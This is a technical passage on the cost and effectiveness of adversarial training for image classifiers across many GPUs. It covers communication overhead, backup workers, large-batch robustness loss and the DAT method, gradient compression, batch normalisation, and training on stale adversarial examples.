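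The last column gives the measured time on eight GPUs minus a quarter of the time on two, which allows a stricter test of the model. According to the model, this excess comes entirely from the all-reduce and should be the same for every K. On CIFAR-10, it is about the same for ordinary and single-step training but nearly doubles with seven attack steps. The extra 0.3 hours is about 40 ms for each of the 29,400 updates. Fixed overheads in the attack steps are a likely cause, since each GPU had only 32 small images to process.

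The all-reduce also cannot explain all the excess time in ordinary training. The excess is about 49 ms per update on CIFAR-10 and 95 ms on Restricted ImageNet, although the network and the size of its gradients are the same. Something else must have slowed the runs on larger photographs, perhaps reading them from storage.

Goodwin and colleagues compare adversarial training on eight GPUs with ordinary training on two when they write that single-step adversarial training is about as fast as ordinary training and seven-step training takes about twice as long. When both use eight GPUs, single-step training on CIFAR-10 takes 1.6 times as long as ordinary training, and seven-step training takes 4.3 times as long. Seven-step training on CIFAR-10 finished sooner on eight GPUs than on two, but it used 24 GPU-hours instead of 18.

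They also list the time each run took to reach its best epoch, the one with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. This time is a poor measure of what the hardware contributed, because it also depends on how early the best epoch comes. For seven-step training on CIFAR-10, it fell from 6.4 hours on two GPUs to 1.3 on eight, almost a fivefold speed-up. But the best epoch was about the 105th on two GPUs and the 65th on eight, so much of the gain came from stopping earlier. In single-step training on Restricted ImageNet, the best epoch came later on eight GPUs, and the time fell only from 17.3 to 10.9 hours.

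### Slow devices and backup workers

A synchronous update takes as long as its slowest device. In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2017) measured this delay in ordinary training with 100 workers, each computing gradients on its own part of the batch. The workers sent their gradients to parameter servers, separate machines that stored and updated the weights. The 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of updates, but the last gradient arrived that quickly in only 30%. The longest wait was 310 seconds. Chen and colleagues list failing hardware and competition from other jobs among the possible causes.

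Chen and colleagues added backup workers to reduce the time spent waiting for slow workers. The system starts N + b workers, updates the weights as soon as any N gradients have arrived, and discards the other b. A larger b shortens the wait but leaves fewer examples in each update, so training needs more updates. When N fell from 100 to 50, the number of updates rose from 76,200 to 137,500. From these measurements, they estimated that a cluster of 100 machines would finish soonest with 96 gradients per update and four backups.

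Another way to avoid waiting is to let each worker update the weights whenever it has a gradient ready. Other workers change the weights while that worker is still computing, so its gradient is out of date when it arrives. With 40 workers, Chen and colleagues found that gradients were on average between about 11 and 39 updates old, depending on the layer. When they simulated such delays on MNIST, an average age of 50 updates raised the error rate from 0.36% to 0.79%. On ImageNet, synchronous training with backups was about half a percentage point more accurate than asynchronous training. It finished 18 hours sooner with 212 workers, but three hours later with 53.

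In adversarial training, the devices wait for each other only once every K + 1 passes, so brief random delays partly cancel out before the all-reduce. A device that is always 10% slower than the others still delays the whole update by about 10% of its computing time. Backup workers waste more computation than in standard training, because each discarded gradient took K + 1 passes to produce.

Some attacks make identical GPUs finish at different times. BulletTrain gives boundary examples ten attack steps and others at most two, so a GPU with many boundary examples takes longer. Speech recognition has a similar problem because some recordings are longer than others. *Training and Inference Efficiency of Encoder-Decoder Speech Models* (2025) coordinates the choice of recordings across GPUs, and the time saved grows with the number of GPUs. An adversarial training program could likewise spread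 the boundary examples evenly across GPUs.

Backup workers do not work with an ordinary all-reduce, which cannot start until every device has joined. *Straggler-Resilient Distributed Machine Learning with Dynamic Backup Workers* (Xiong, Singh and colleagues, 2021) adapts them to systems without parameter servers. Each worker averages its weights with those of a few neighbours, and an algorithm keeps adjusting how many neighbours the worker waits for.

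### Early runs on ImageNet

The first adversarial training runs on the full ImageNet dataset relied on large clusters. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used 53 workers, each with one Nvidia P100 GPU, and 17 parameter servers running on CPUs. Each update used gradients from 50 workers, with the other three as backups. Each worker processed 32 images, for a global batch of 1,600. Training took about six days. They also tried asynchronous updates, but stale gradients led to poor results.

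Kannan and colleagues showed that multi-step adversarial training could work at this scale, but the defence was weak. Robust accuracy under the strongest attack they tried was 3.9%, compared with 0.7% after ordinary training. It rose to 27.9% when they also penalised the model for giving different outputs on an image and its attacked version. Their attacks used at most ten steps and aimed at a chosen wrong class, which is harder for an attacker than causing an arbitrary error.

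Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used 128 V100 GPUs and 30 attack steps. Each GPU again handled 32 images, for a global batch of 4,096. Their ResNet-101 reached a robust accuracy of 49.7% under a ten-step attack, before they added their denoising layers. They attribute their strong results partly to implementing adversarial training successfully. The comparison with Kannan and colleagues does not isolate the effect of the larger cluster, because the networks and other details also differed.

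In 2019, *Instance adaptive adversarial training* followed the same set-up with a method that chooses a separate perturbation limit for each image.

| Run | Network | GPUs | Global batch | Running time (hours) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Inception v3 | 53 P100 | 1,600 | about 144 | about 7,600 |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 128 V100 | 4,096 | about 38 | about 4,900 |
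| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 128 V100 | 4,096 | about 52 | about 6,700 |
| *Instance adaptive adversarial training* | ResNet-50 | 64 V100 | 2,048 | 92 | 5,888 |
| same | ResNet-101 | 128 V100 | 4,096 | 78 | 9,984 |
| same | ResNet-152 | 128 V100 | 4,096 | 94 | 12,032 |

None of these groups published training times for fewer GPUs, so their parallel efficiency is unknown. A rough calculation suggests that it could have been high. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so Xie and colleagues needed about 34,400 updates over 110 epochs. For ResNet-101, each update took four seconds, or about 130 ms for each of the 31 passes. Even if the GPUs had waited 200 ms for each all-reduce, communication would have taken up only 5% of the time. In ordinary training, with one pass per update, the same wait would have taken up more than 60%.

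The ResNet-101 run took a day and a half on the cluster. Assuming perfect scaling efficiency, the same run would have taken about 200 days on a single V100.

The longer times in the last two rows come partly from extra attacks. The method runs up to two more ten-step attacks to choose the limit for an image, which raises the number of passes per update from 31 to about 51. That would explain a time up to 1.6 times as long as that of Xie and colleagues, but the measured times were 2.1 and 1.8 times as long, even though the attacks ran in half precision. The two groups used different software, which may account for some of the difference.

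These running times are now mostly of historical interest because Wong and colleagues made single-step training competitive in 2020. Single-step training needs two passes per update, whereas Xie and colleagues needed 31. It also does less computation per all-reduce, so a cluster of 128 GPUs would be less efficient for it. Both groups kept 32 images on each GPU, so the global batch grew with the cluster, and large batches change how a network learns. Later methods such as DAT, a form of distributed adversarial training for large batches, address this and can compress gradients to shorten the all-reduce.

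### Avoiding needless synchronisation

A program can lose most of the benefit of several GPUs through a simple mistake. PyTorch's hooks react to any backward pass that produces weight gradients, and they cannot tell an attack step from a weight update. If the attack calls the usual `backward()` function on the distributed model, the devices average their weight gradients after every attack step, although the attack needs only the input gradients. The time per update becomes

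$$T_{\text{needless}}(M) = (K+1)\left(\frac{t}{M} + c\right)$$

In the earlier example with K = 7, an update on eight GPUs then takes 200 ms instead of 60 ms. The speed-up falls from 5.3 to 1.6, the same as for ordinary training, and adding attack steps no longer improves it. The results are still correct if the program clears the weight gradients before the update, so slow training may be the only sign of the problem.

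The simplest solution is to run the attack on the original model, which PyTorch keeps inside the distributed wrapper as `module`, and use `torch.autograd.grad` to compute the gradient for the images alone. This avoids both the needless exchange and computing weight gradients during the attack. Only the final pass, on the finished adversarial examples, has to go through the wrapper, and it should use `backward()`. According to PyTorch's documentation, the wrapper does not work with `torch.autograd.grad`, because its averaging depends on gradients accumulating in the weights' own storage.

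If the attack has to go through the wrapper, the program can run the attack inside a `no_sync()` block, which turns off gradient averaging. Li and colleagues designed this feature for ordinary training in which several batches contribute to one update, and it has two pitfalls for adversarial training.

The forward pass must be inside the `no_sync` block. If only the backward pass is inside, the devices still synchronise, and the programmer gets no error message. A thread on PyTorch's forum, *DistributedDataParallel.no_sync with multiple forwards*, shows that the devices do not synchronise when the forward pass is inside the block and the backward pass comes after it.

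The other pitfall can change the trained model. Inside the block, weight gradients from successive `backward()` calls add up on each device, and the next synchronised pass averages these sums across devices. After seven attack steps, the update would combine eight gradients, seven of them from unfinished adversarial examples. The program must therefore reset the weight gradients to zero between the attack and the final pass.

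The program can also fail if the attack runs for a different number of steps on each device. Both the forward pass through the wrapper and the backward pass that follows can require all devices to take part. If the attack stops as soon as it has fooled the model on every image in a device's part of the batch, one device may finish after three steps while another continues to seven. Their calls then no longer match, and the program can hang or combine mismatched gradients. Running the attack on the original model avoids this as long as none of the model's layers communicates across devices, because the devices then communicate only for the weight update.

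The same problem occurs when one device runs out of training examples before the others. PyTorch does not divide the data itself, so the program has to give each device the same number of batches. If the data is uneven, the `join()` function lets devices that finish early make matching communication calls until the rest are done. It does not cover communication elsewhere in the model, such as synchronised batch normalisation. Programs with such communication have to use a setting that stops all devices with an error as soon as one runs out of data.

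## Keeping robustness when the batch grows with the number of machines

Splitting a fixed batch over more GPUs leaves each GPU with fewer examples, until fixed overheads and the all-reduce take up most of the time. Users therefore often keep the per-device batch constant and let the global batch grow with the number of devices. This keeps every GPU busy, but each epoch contains fewer weight updates, and the model can lose robustness.

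### Fewer updates per epoch

Suppose each of M GPUs processes B examples per update, where B now stands for the per-device batch, and the training set has N examples. An epoch then has N/(MB) updates. If each GPU computes for a time a per update and then waits a time c for the all-reduce, the epoch time and the speed-up over one GPU are

$$T_{\text{epoch}}(M) = \frac{N}{MB}\,(a + c), \qquad S(M) = \frac{Ma}{a + c}$$

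When the batch grows with the number of machines, the speed-up has no ceiling, unlike in the timing model for a fixed global batch, and parallel efficiency stays at a/(a + c) as long as c does not grow. In the earlier invented example with seven attack steps, a is 320 ms and c is 20 ms. Eight GPUs that split the original batch were 5.3 times as fast as one, but if each processes a batch of the original size, an epoch is 7.5 times as fast.

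A larger global batch makes each update less noisy, because the update averages over more images, but it also means fewer updates per epoch. On ImageNet, a global batch of 512 gives 2,500 updates per epoch and one of 3,072 gives 417. Over 30 epochs, the total falls from 75,000 to 12,500.

One remedy is to raise the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. A common rule raises it in proportion to the batch size. *DIVEBATCH* (2025) applied this rule to ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a starting rate of 1.6 for batches of 2,048, and training became unstable. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) compared batches of 1 to 4,096 examples and found that training with large batches was more sensitive to every optimiser setting. It suggests this is because large batches need large steps, which rely on the gradient further from the point where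 it was computed.

Some indirect evidence, from ordinary rather than adversarial training, suggests that the missing updates do more harm than the large batch itself. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) trained a small network for 39,000 updates at every batch size from 32 to 384. The Lipschitz constant of a network limits how much its output can change for a given change in the input. Larger batches made this constant less variable, consistent with a formula that assumes batch size affects only the noise in the gradients.

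### The robustness lost on 36 GPUs

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, measured the loss for adversarial training and proposed a method, DAT, to reduce it. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 30 epochs, first on one machine with six V100 GPUs and then on six such machines, increasing the global batch from 512 to 3,072. Attacks could change each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and training used either one or four attack steps.

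| Training method | GPUs | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds per epoch | Of which communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, small batch | 6 | 62.70% | 40.38% | 37.46% | 6,022 | not measured |
| Four steps, large batch | 36 | 57.09% | 34.02% | 30.98% | 1,932 | 865 |
| Four steps, DAT | 36 | 63.75% | 38.45% | 36.04% | 1,960 | 898 |
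| One step, small batch | 6 | 58.99% | 40.78% | 37.18% | 1,544 | not measured |
| One step, large batch | 36 | 55.04% | 35.03% | 32.16% | 1,080 | 863 |
| One step, DAT | 36 | 58.02% | 40.27% | 36.02% | 1,109 | 859 |

Simply enlarging the batch lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 6.5 percentage points with four attack steps and by 5.0 with one. DAT recovered a little over three quarters of the loss in both cases. With four steps, DAT was also more accurate on unchanged images than the small-batch run.

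All figures are averages over three runs. Zhang and colleagues report that robust accuracy under PGD varied by around half a percentage point for four-step DAT and 1.5 points for single-step DAT. So the remaining AutoAttack gap of 1.4 points with four steps is probably real, while the gap of 1.2 points with one step could be due to chance.

Ordinary training tolerates large batches better, although these results include no matched comparison. *Accelerating Large Batch Training via Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio (GSNR)* (2023) cites results for ordinary ResNet-50 training on ImageNet with LAMB, the optimiser DAT also uses. Accuracy fell from 77.11% to 76.42% when the batch grew from about 2,000 to 32,000.

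### A separate step size for each layer

DAT's main ingredient is a layerwise adaptive learning rate. At update t, it changes the weights of layer i as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1,i} = \theta_{t,i} - \frac{\tau(\|\theta_{t,i}\|_2)\,\eta_t}{\|u_{t,i}\|_2}\,u_{t,i}, \qquad \tau(z) = \min\{\max\{z, c_l\}, c_u\}$$

Here θ_i stands for the weights of one layer, and the double bars for Euclidean length. The direction u comes from an ordinary optimiser. Dividing u by its length keeps only its direction, so the size of a layer's gradients doesn't affect how far its weights move. All layers share the learning rate η. The function τ returns the length of the layer's weight vector, but never less than c_l or more than c_u, which were 0 and 10 in the experiments.

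Each layer therefore moves by a distance of τη. If η = 0.01, two layers whose weight vectors have lengths 5 and 0.5 move by 0.05 and 0.005, which is 1% of their length in both cases. A layer of length 20 reaches the upper limit and moves by 0.1, or 0.5% of its length.

When all layers share one learning rate, the most sensitive layer limits how high that rate can go. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) describes LARS, an earlier version of the same idea, which prevents layers with unusually large gradients from taking disproportionately large steps. LARS usually takes the direction of each step from gradient descent with momentum, while LAMB takes it from Adam, an optimiser that also adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients.

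The comparison does not isolate the effect of the layerwise rate. The small-batch runs used gradient descent with momentum, and the direct large-batch versions presumably did too, while DAT used LAMB. LAMB adds Adam's per-weight adjustment as well as the layerwise rate. For starting rates above 0.2, DAT also raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs. Any of these changes could have contributed to the recovery.

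The learning-rate schedule also matters. Wong and colleagues recommended a cyclic schedule, in which the rate rises and then falls, for single-step training. Zhang and colleagues found that this schedule performed much worse with large batches on CIFAR-10, because too few updates remained to complete the cycle properly. They lowered the rate at fixed epochs instead.

More training data can also make up for the updates lost when the batch grows. Zhang and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 and trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on 12 machines with a global batch of 1,536. With 550,000 images, 100 epochs contain about 35,800 updates, nearly as many as the 39,100 in 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone with batches of 128. AutoAttack accuracy was 58.35%, compared with the 59.53% listed for small-batch training on RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

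In *Revisiting LARS for Large Batch Training Generalization of Neural Networks*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) change the layerwise learning rate over time. They report up to 2% better classification than the large-batch optimisers LARS and LAMB, but this does not establish a gain in robustness.

### Training time and the network connection

With four attack steps, DAT on 36 GPUs was 3.07 times as fast per epoch as the small-batch run on 6 GPUs, a parallel efficiency of 51%. Thirty epochs took about 16 hours instead of 50, but used nearly twice the GPU-hours. Without the 898 seconds of communication in each epoch, the speed-up would have been 5.67.

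The time per update explains these figures. An update took about 2.4 seconds on six GPUs. On 36 GPUs, it took about 2.5 seconds of computation followed by 2.2 seconds of communication. The machines were connected by one-gigabit-per-second Ethernet, and the gradients of ResNet-50 on ImageNet take up about 100 megabytes. In a ring all-reduce, where each machine exchanges data only with its neighbours, six machines each send about 1.7 times that amount. This takes at least 1.3 seconds over this connection, so the slow Ethernet accounts for most of the communication time.

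Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on a cluster with InfiniBand, a fast network between machines, and NVLink, a fast connection between the GPUs inside each machine. Communication time fell to 15 seconds per epoch, and accuracy barely changed. If computing time stayed the same, an epoch took about 1,077 seconds, a speed-up of 5.6 and an efficiency of 93%.

Single-step training gained much less from the extra machines on the slow network. It was only 1.39 times as fast on six times as many GPUs, because communication took 859 of the 1,109 seconds. Single-step training makes two passes for each all-reduce, while four-step training makes five.

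On a slow network, the larger cluster was a poor choice for someone who cares mainly about robustness. Single-step training on six GPUs took 1,544 seconds per epoch and reached 37.18% accuracy under AutoAttack. Four-step DAT on 36 GPUs took longer and reached 36.04%, though its accuracy on unchanged images was almost five points higher.

### Compressing the gradients

When a faster network is unavailable, the devices can send each gradient component with fewer bits. DAT uses a randomised form of rounding. It divides each component by the length of the whole gradient vector g, then rounds the result to a neighbouring multiple of 1/s, where s = 2ᵇ for b bits:

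$$Q(g_i) = \|g\|_2\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\xi_i$$

Here ξ is the rounded value. If a component lies 30% of the way from one multiple to the next, the program rounds it up with probability 0.3 and down otherwise. The compressed gradient is therefore correct on average, but noisier.

At 8 bits the rounding noise is large. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so a typical component of the gradient vector is about 1/5,000 of the vector's length, while the smallest non-zero value is 1/256 of that length. If the program computes the length over all layers together, it rounds a typical component to zero about 95% of the time. At 16 bits the smallest non-zero value is 1/65,536 of the length, and a typical component is about 13 times as large.

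In one-sided compression, each device compresses the gradient it sends. In two-sided compression, a central server also compresses the average it sends back. The table gives accuracy on unchanged images, robust accuracy under PGD and communication time per epoch.

| Gradient format | Four steps: unchanged | Four steps: PGD | Four steps: seconds | One step: unchanged | One step: PGD | One step: seconds |
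|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 63.75% | 38.45% | 898 | 58.02% | 40.27% | 859 |
| 16 bits | 61.77% | 38.40% | 850 | 54.71% | 39.29% | 849 |
| 8 bits, one-sided | 56.53% | 37.90% | 592 | 50.11% | 36.38% | 594 |
| 8 bits, two-sided | 53.09% | 34.59% | 1,091 | 48.27% | 33.20% | 1,013 |
| 32 bits, fast network | 63.43% | 38.55% | 15 | 57.60% | 41.70% | 15 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that 8-bit compression lowered robust accuracy by only 0.55 points in four-step training, but it also lowered accuracy on unchanged images by more than seven points. In single-step training, compression lowered robust accuracy by about four points and accuracy on unchanged images by about eight.

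The time saved was also modest. One-sided 8-bit compression cut the data by three quarters but communication time by only a third, perhaps because encoding and decoding also take time. With four attack steps, an epoch would shrink from 1,960 to about 1,650 seconds. Two-sided compression sent the least data but took the longest. It used a parameter server instead of a ring, and a central server can become a bottleneck when every machine sends to it at once. The fast network saved almost three times as much time as one-sided compression and did not clearly reduce accuracy.

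### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how close DAT comes to a stationary point, a set of weights at which the gradient of the worst-case loss Ψ is zero. Let A be the expected squared length of that gradient, averaged over T updates. Then

$$A = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{MB}} + q + \varepsilon\right), \qquad q = \min\big(4^{-b}\,d,\; 2^{-b}\sqrt{d}\big)$$

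The O means that constant factors are missing on the right, where the terms have the following meanings:

- 1/√T shrinks as the number of updates grows.
- σ/√(MB) comes from the noise σ in the gradient of a single example, and shrinks as the global batch MB grows.
- q comes from compressing the gradients of d weights to b bits. For 25 million weights, it is about 0.006 at 16 bits and about 20 at 8 bits.
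- ε measures how far the attack falls short of the worst possible change. More machines do not reduce it.

The first two terms pull in opposite directions when the number of epochs is fixed. If training processes D examples in total, counting repeats, then T = D/(MB) and the terms become

$$\sqrt{\frac{MB}{D}} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{MB}}$$

A sixfold batch multiplies the first term by 2.4 and divides the second by the same factor. The sum is smallest at some intermediate batch size, but no one can calculate that size for a real network without the missing constants. More data raises D and so allows a larger batch, which is consistent with the good result with 500,000 extra images.

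Even a very small bound would not guarantee robustness, because the worst-case loss can be high at a stationary point. The proof also leaves out momentum, which the experiments used. The full form of the bound divides by c_l, the lower limit in the layerwise formula, so it is infinite when c_l is zero, as it was in the experiments.

The most doubtful assumption is that the attack's objective is strongly concave. For a loss φ and any two permitted changes δ and δ′ to an image, this means that some μ > 0 satisfies

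$$\varphi(\delta') \le \varphi(\delta) + \langle\nabla\varphi(\delta),\, \delta'-\delta\rangle - \frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta'-\delta\|^2$$

The loss must then curve downward everywhere over the permitted changes, with a curvature of at least μ, so that it has a single peak. In the proof, this puts any nearly optimal attack close to that peak, so the attack gives nearly the right weight gradient.

A short calculation shows that networks such as ResNet-50 violate this assumption. They use the ReLU function, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. When batch normalisation uses stored averages, the network's outputs z are linear in the image, up to a constant, within each region where the same ReLUs are active. The usual classification loss for the correct class y is

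$$L = \log\sum_j e^{z_j} - z_y$$

This function is convex in z, so it is also convex in δ within each region. Strong concavity requires a function to curve downwards, which a convex function never does. The random-restart experiment by Mądry and colleagues is also consistent with a loss that has several peaks, since 20 short attacks found more errors than one longer attack.

Zhang and colleagues say that they need the assumption to make the analysis tractable, and that penalising the size of the change could justify it. A strong enough penalty would indeed make a smooth loss dome-shaped. But the attack would then solve a different problem that favours smaller changes, whereas the PGD attacks in the experiments could use the full permitted range without penalty. The theorem is therefore better read as an account of which errors matter than as a guarantee for the trained networks.

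### Batch normalisation during attacks

Batch normalisation subtracts an average from each of a layer's outputs and divides by a standard deviation. In the DAT experiments, each GPU processed about 85 images, whether there were six GPUs or 36. If each GPU computed its averages from its own images, as is the default, they would have covered about the same number of images either way, so they are unlikely to have caused the loss of robustness.

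Keeping the per-device batch constant may also have kept the attacks from weakening. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that attacks on larger batches produced weaker adversarial examples, though how much weaker depended on the model and the attack. Each GPU attacks only its own examples, so adding GPUs does not enlarge the batch that each attack works on.

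Synchronised batch normalisation is attractive when memory limits each GPU to a few images, but it is slow during attacks. ResNet-50 has 53 such layers, and each needs one exchange in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. Four attack steps and one weight update therefore need 530 exchanges, which would take about half a second at one millisecond each. The attack on one image would also depend on images held by other GPUs, because all the images affect the shared averages.

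A program can avoid both problems by running the attack with the stored averages that batch normalisation normally uses at test time. However, these averages may not fit the attacked images. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, observed that adversarial images shift the inputs to batch normalisation, making the stored averages inaccurate. When they used averages from the test batch instead, the extra vulnerability caused by batch normalisation disappeared.

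Researchers have also disagreed about which images should share a batch. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommended mixing unchanged and adversarial images when training on ImageNet with batch normalisation. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that removing the unchanged images raised robustness by 18.3%. It attributes the gain to the two kinds of image having different distributions, which a single set of averages fits poorly. Giving each kind its own batch normalisation also made the network much more robust.

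When training on several GPUs mixes clean and adversarial images, every GPU should get the same proportion of each, or the normalisation averages will differ needlessly between GPUs. Separate normalisation layers for the two kinds avoid this but leave fewer images for each average. With 32 images per GPU, half of them adversarial, each average would cover only 16.

Batch normalisation layers affect robustness enough to matter. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, gave a CIFAR-10 network some robustness by adversarially fine-tuning only these layers.

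### Batch sizes in later work

Small batches remain common in research on small images. *Robust Alignment* (2026) and *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) both train with batches of 128 for 110 epochs, which gives about 43,000 updates on CIFAR-10.

Larger batches can still give high robustness when there is enough data, even without LAMB. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) searched for the best settings for training on artificial CIFAR-10 images and chose a batch of 1,024 for up to 10 million images and 2,048 for more. They used gradient descent with momentum and lowered the learning rate from 0.3 to 0.1 as the dataset grew. Their largest dataset had 300 million images, enough for about 146,000 updates at a batch of 2,048, and their best network reached an AutoAttack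 accuracy of 74%.

The small-batch run that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison was short relative to other ImageNet work. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) used networks trained with the same batch size of 512 for 90 epochs instead of 30. That is about 225,000 updates, 18 times as many as in DAT. A longer schedule might reduce the loss from large batches, but it would use up some of the time saved.

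Some recent projects use several devices without a large global batch. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) split a global batch of 256 images across eight copies of the model running on TPUs, Google's AI chips, so each copy processed 32 images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adversarially fine-tuned a model for images and text with about 20 billion weights on four Nvidia H100 GPUs, each processing only six examples per update.

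At the other extreme, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for about a week on hundreds of TPU chips. Training used more than five billion examples, with two to four attack steps each. Under attacks that changed colour values by at most 4, the model classified 60.0% of ImageNet test images correctly, versus 42.5% for the best earlier CLIP model in the comparison. The earlier models had received only brief adversarial training on ImageNet, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of batch size.

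The loss in CLIP training also depends on the whole batch. It compares every image with every caption and every caption with every image, so a larger batch gives the model more wrong pairs to reject. The attack on one image therefore depends on the other images, as it does with synchronised batch normalisation. If the comparison spans several devices, they have to exchange image embeddings at every attack step to compute the exact loss.

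## Computing attacks and weight updates at the same time

Splitting a batch over several GPUs shortens each pass, but every update still needs K + 1 passes in sequence. The attack on the next batch has to wait for the newest weights unless the program uses stale adversarial examples, which are computed against slightly older weights. In that case, some devices can prepare the next batches while another updates the weights.

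Training on stale adversarial examples differs from the asynchronous training that Kannan and colleagues tried on ImageNet, in which the weight gradients were out of date. With stale examples, the device that updates the weights computes the gradient at the current weights, but the perturbation in each image was computed for earlier weights, so it may no longer be the one that harms the model most.

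### Worker GPUs and a trainer GPU

Bhat, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, built a system for MNIST that computed attacks and weight updates at the same time. Up to seven worker GPUs each ran complete K-step attacks on batches of 128 images and put the results in a queue in shared memory. One trainer GPU took batches from the queue and updated the weights once per batch. Bhat and colleagues limited the length of the queue because the weights keep changing while examples wait, which leaves the attacks out of date.

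With a queue, each worker computes attacks on a whole batch. Splitting one batch across eight GPUs would give each only 16 small images, too few to use the GPU fully.

Counting passes gives the speed-up to expect. Suppose an attack step and a weight update each take one pass. A worker then needs K passes per batch, so W workers together deliver a batch every K/W passes. The trainer can use at most one batch per pass. The time per update, in passes, and the speed-up over one GPU are therefore

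$$T = \max\left(\frac{K}{W},\, 1\right), \qquad S = \frac{K+1}{\max(K/W,\, 1)}$$

The table shows the result for K = 8, the number of attack steps in these experiments.

| Workers (W) | GPUs including the trainer | Passes per update | Predicted speed-up | Parallel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8.0 | 1.1 | 56% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 84% |
| 7 | 8 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 98% |
| 8 | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 100% |
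| 15 | 16 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 56% |

With a single worker, the trainer is idle for seven passes out of eight. Bhat and colleagues also observed this idle time, and suggest that the trainer could use it to compute attacks. With K workers, the trainer is always busy, and any further workers only fill the queue and then wait for space. Each update now takes one pass, so adversarial training takes as long as ordinary training, although the total computation is unchanged.

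The measured speed-up was nearly 5 on seven GPUs and slightly over 5 on eight, where it was levelling off. Bhat and colleagues explain that the workers had begun to produce batches faster than the trainer could use them, as one would expect with about eight workers at K = 8. But by the formula, the speed-up should level off at 9, so the trainer must have spent time on more than computing gradients. The eight-GPU run took nine minutes, or about 9 ms for each of its 60,000 updates, while the one-GPU run took only about 5 ms per pass. Copying images and weights between GPUs may account for the difference.

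### Where the 26-fold reduction came from

Bhat and colleagues report that training time fell from 4 hours to 9 minutes, a 26-fold reduction. The 4-hour figure is for earlier code from Mądry's laboratory, which used 40 attack steps and waited for each attack to finish. Lowering the number of steps, K, from 40 to 8 made training about 5 times as fast, close to the ratio of 41 to 9 passes. Using eight GPUs sped it up by a further factor of slightly over 5.

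The parallel part finished sooner but used more total GPU time. One GPU would have needed about 48 minutes with K = 8, while eight GPUs took nine minutes, or 72 GPU-minutes.

On MNIST, using fewer attack steps did not reduce robustness as long as K was at least 8. Networks trained this way reached a robust accuracy of 89–91%, even under attacks with many more steps. Results for a network trained with K = 4 were misleading. It classified 99.98% of test images correctly under four-step attacks computed on itself, but only 54–60% when Bhat and colleagues computed the same attacks on networks trained with K = 8 or 128. Training had distorted the network's gradients, so short attacks failed to find its errors. This problem is known as gradient shattering.

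### How old the examples can be

Some delay is unavoidable in a system like this one. While a worker runs one attack, the trainer uses about one batch from each of the W workers. Even if the worker started with the newest weights, its example is therefore about W updates old when it reaches the queue. It then becomes one update older for every batch ahead of it.

Bhat and colleagues measured the effect of delay by simulating it on a single GPU. They filled a queue with s batches before training started, then added one new batch and removed the oldest at every update, so each example was exactly s updates old. They set s to powers of two from 1 to 1,024. Up to s = 32, robust accuracy on test images stayed at about 90%, and accuracy on unchanged images stayed at about 98%. Beyond 32, robust accuracy fell to about 5%.

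With a delay of s = 64 updates, the network still did well on the stale examples it was training on, but much worse on fresh attacks against its current weights. The pixels changed by the attacks looked almost random without the delay, but with it they formed a line segment that moved across the image and back as training went on.

Bhat and colleagues compare this to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which one player's moves arrive late. If the network favours rock, the attacker answers with paper, but the network doesn't see the paper for several turns and keeps playing rock. When the paper arrives, the network switches to scissors. The attacker then changes to rock, which also arrives late, and the two keep circling.

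A model with a single weight w shows the same effect. Let the loss be wδ, where the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1. The best attack is the sign of w, and the worst-case loss |w| is lowest at w = 0. If the attacker sees the weight from s updates ago and each update moves w by η, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_{t-s})$$

When w passes zero, the attack keeps its old sign for s more updates, so w overshoots by about ηs before it turns back. It then swings between −ηs and ηs, completing a cycle in about 4s updates. With no delay, w stays within η of zero. A smaller learning rate should therefore allow the use of older examples. But the swings in this model grow gradually with s, so the model does not explain why robustness collapsed suddenly beyond 32.

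Adibi, Mitra and Hassani (2023), in *Min-Max Optimization under Delays*, found that a delay of one update can stop a standard method for min-max problems from converging. The method, extra-gradient, takes a trial step for both players and then uses the gradients at that point for the real step. When x is chosen to minimise the product ⟨x, y⟩ and y to maximise it, extra-gradient converges with fresh gradients but diverges when every gradient is one update old. They also prove that simultaneous gradient steps by both players still converge if the gradients are bounded, but their bound on the number of updates needed grows in proportion to the longest delay.

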